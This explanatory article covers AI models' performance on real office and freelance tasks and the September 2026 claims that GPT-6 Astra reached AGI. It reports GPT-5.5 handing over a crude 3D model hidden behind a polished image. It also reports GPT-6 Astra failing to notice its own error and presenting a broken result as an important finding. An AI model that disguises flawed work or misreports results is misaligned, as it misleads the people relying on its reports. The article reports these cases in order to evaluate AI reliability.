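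If she keeps checking everything, 99% accuracy cuts the time per report only from 60 minutes to 54.6. She saves much more time once she can safely stop checking. At 90% accuracy, that makes sense only if a missed mistake would take less than about nine hours of work to fix. At 99%, the limit rises to about 83 hours. A model that does only slightly better on a test can therefore make a large difference in an office, provided people know it is that reliable.

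Work with hidden faults takes longer to check. One freelance project required a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, because the problem was noticeable only after opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to check the work, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the humans passed 8.3%. An AI that can't operate design software well enough to do the work also can't use it to inspect the work properly. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

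In offices, colleagues often do the checking. In a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that somebody then had to redo (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The surveyors estimated that this costs an organisation of 10,000 people $9 million a year, or $900 per person.

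Failed attempts also cost money. If every freelance project used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in AI fees, while the original clients paid about $600 per project on average. The $950 is an upper limit, and a company that knew which projects suited the model would pay far less. But it would first have to find out which ones did, and someone would still have to check the results.

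### Current models at Epoch AI

In the most recent test, from November 2026, Hong tried six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of overall AI ability.

In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements for each task. The two best-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

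Partial credit can make an AI's score much higher than the share of its work that needs no correction. Suppose each piece of work has 20 requirements, and an AI has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but it meets all the requirements only 36% of the time. If its chance on each requirement rises to 99%, its average score rises by four points, while the share of work that needs no correction more than doubles, to 82%.

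The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the tested models' output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't notice its mistake and reported the result as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one. Eleven tasks from one small organisation can't represent office work in general, though few other tests of AI use a particular employer's actual standard.

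OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra are more favorable. On a test of legal assignments, the model passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. The test includes a detailed brief, which may partly explain the result. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

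### Whether the gap will close

On one reading of this evidence, AI becomes useful for a kind of work some months after it starts to do well on tests of that work. In a small example from Epoch AI, researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job in February 2026, and it failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it.

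The freelance results support the same conclusion. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the number of projects the best agent completed rose from 6 to 38 out of 240, so its odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would complete about 58% of the projects by spring 2027 and about 91% by early 2028. But two results are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the gain came from better tools and longer time limits, which won't give the same boost again.

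The other reading is that the gap persists wherever success is hard to verify, because developers then have no reliable marks to train models on. If they used something like the AI judge, they would partly be training models to produce attractive pictures of badly designed bathrooms. Research, for example, is hard to mark. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion from a small sample.

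Most of the evidence for this second reading comes from a single point in time. It shows that AI is worse at open-ended work, but not that AI has stopped improving at it. The Remote Labor Index is a counterexample to the strongest version of that reading, because agents got much better at its projects within a year even though an AI judge can't mark them reliably. More plausibly, AI reaches a usable standard later on work that is hard to check, and employers then take longer to find out that it has.

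Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect a change closer to the one seen by programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to delegate to AI and checking its work.

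## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Neither man named a test that Astra had passed, and researchers had not yet tried the model on many of the tests they had proposed for AGI.

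### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman qualified his claim heavily. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold." OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term AGI.

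Earlier in 2026, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That comes close to a stated standard, and Astra's scores don't clearly meet it. Astra got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating processes with many steps.

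Huang has used the word more loosely. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI, after Fridman suggested an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang had in mind an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away", and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Shortly before his September post, he told investors on a call that the AGI milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot. The post didn't define AGI, but it mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 coming next. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang may still be right, but his financial interest is a good reason to want a test that someone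 else can run.

### Why researchers disagreed

The AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar point about Brockman in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it against. The lack of a definition is equally a problem for anyone who says Astra is not AGI.

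Other researchers pointed to something Astra lacks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would disqualify Astra only if AGI has to match every human ability.

Musser interviewed two early AGI researchers for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and both also rejected the claims. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. His standard concerns how a machine learns, so an AI that did every job in the economy could still fail it.

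Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, when language models began doing things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. He and Bach could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### The tests Astra had taken

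A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and notes that no test is generally accepted. The table lists some of those tests, along with other benchmarks on which Astra has a score.

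| Test | What the AI has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Solve research-level maths problems | 97.6% |
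| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee | None possible without a robot |

Results from earlier models are only indirect evidence. GPT-4.5 fooled judges in five-minute chats in 2025, so Astra likely could too, but nobody can infer from this how Astra would do against experts with two hours to expose it. The Society also says that Astra hasn't been tested on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. These include most of the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part score.

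Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, the most impressive achievement of those weeks. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then turned it into a form that a computer could check. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI is crediting Astra with the other model's abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman and the press emphasized Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 most. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the games, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore scores how few actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes.

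ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who gave up on a level don't affect its standard, which is probably why the average tester would score well below 100% (OpenAI estimates 48% on the public games).

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This software, called a harness, passes the model a text version of the screen, collects its next action, and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still read.

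The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard harness also cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The adapted harness keeps the reasoning from move to move and summarises a long record instead of cutting it. These two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

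Both tests used the same Astra model. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Both scores are useful. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted harness is a better guide to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT. It is also closer to the conditions of the human test, where players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

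Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still eightfold. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness and 30.16% without it. Its test may not have used the same games as ARC Prize's, but the result suggests that a near-perfect score can depend heavily on the harness.

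ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, and repeated this after testing Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Open environments such as hospitals and roads have none of these properties. Walsh adds that the games measure only one part of human intelligence, the ability to adapt to new puzzles.

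The result did contradict ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In response to Huang, Marcus pointed to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (10 in 11) to break even.

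A panel of judges will decide, and can count a task as done if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This rule avoids a problem with the Metaculus checklist, which can stay open just because nobody has tested AI on an old video game.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear |
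| 2. Do the same for a new novel | Unclear |
| 3. Write obituaries up to the New York Times' standard without inventing facts | Unclear |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong. Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
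| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Promising. Early testers at Latent Space considered Astra a fully capable engineer, which is a lower standard than bug-free |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Unclear |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Unclear |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Strong in mathematics. OpenAI's unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof |
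| 10. Translate proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Strong. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |

When Astra came out, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the bet's ten tasks, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums. The Navier–Stokes proof followed within days. The bet allows different systems to do different tasks, as long as they aren't ten completely separate systems, so a proof by an unreleased model can count even though it can't support a claim about Astra. The judges would still have to decide whether a proof is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. If they reject AI's books and screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, including the scientific discovery.

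Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. It also points out that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition, which requires AI to match only a well-educated adult. Marcus and Brundage's own description of the tasks supports the objection, since they say that four are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the limits of the most proficient people. An ordinary adult would score four, and a lawyer who was also a superb programmer would score six. An AI that failed the bet could still be as general as almost anyone alive, so a pass would be much more informative than a failure.

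### What depends on the word

Until recently, a declaration of AGI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the partnership terms that began in 2019, OpenAI decided whether it had achieved AGI.

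The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had since agreed on a financial threshold, AI systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. This threshold is easier to check than the charter's wording, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A popular chatbot might meet it through advertising, while an AI that cured diseases would not if its developer gave away the results.

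The companies have rewritten the terms twice since then, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts. In October 2025 they announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They haven't said publicly whether the panel still has a role. A year before Astra, a formal declaration that "we're there" could have started a dispute over very valuable rights. By September 2026 Brockman could say it freely, and he told reporters that the term AGI no longer had contractual consequences.

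Today the term AGI matters mostly for publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term." Huang's post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI." Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there and was raising about $3 billion at the time. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the stock market didn't react to Huang's announcement, so investors seem to have discounted these claims.

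People also don't need to call a system AGI to make decisions about its safety. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution because, he argued, no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The strength of his argument doesn't depend on whether Astra is AGI.

### Judging a claim of arrival

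*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, also proposes a way to tell whether a definition is good enough to settle a public claim. It rates each definition high, partial or low on five questions. The table gives its ratings for OpenAI's charter and ARC Prize's approach.

| Question | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a test that independent evaluators could apply? | Partial | High |
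| Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow afterwards? | Partial | High |
| Does it state how autonomous the system must be? | Partial | Partial |
| Does it state whom or what the system must match? | Partial | High |
| Does the rule mean the same thing over time? | Partial | Partial |

The charter compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify the occupations, quality of work, cost or amount of supervision. ARC Prize has an actual test that compares AI with ordinary people facing unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize loses a mark for stability because it replaces its games with harder ones as AI improves, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

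The charter's rating of "partial" for autonomy is debatable. The paper's reason is that the charter's definition only implies a position, but that definition includes the words "highly autonomous". The rating still seems right, because nobody has said how much help a highly autonomous system may have. The author also chose and rated the definitions alone, and other people might rate them differently.

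A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules. OpenAI wrote its charter and can revise it. ARC Prize is a non-profit, but it also controls its own test.

On public evidence, Astra meets neither definition. The charter's definition requires outperforming people at most valuable work with little supervision. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or sent back everything it produced in their October test. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can learn, and a set of puzzle games is too small a sample of those skills to show that Astra meets it. Huang's claim can't be tested this way because he set no condition for Astra to meet.

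Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, uses a comparison to explain why people managed for so long without a precise definition of AGI. Someone driving to the San Francisco Bay Area from far away doesn't need to know which city they are going to, because the route is the same. Near the end, they have to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Suppose AI will meet three definitions of AGI in 2027, 2030 and 2035. In 2000 these dates were 27, 30 and 35 years away, and the differences hardly affected anyone's plans. At the end of 2026 they are one, four and nine years away, and a government that prepares for the wrong date could be years too late.

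The comparison understates how much vague definitions affected older forecasts, though. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast by 75 years, even though both dates were decades away. A vague definition is harmless in a long-range forecast only if its possible meanings would be met at about the same time.
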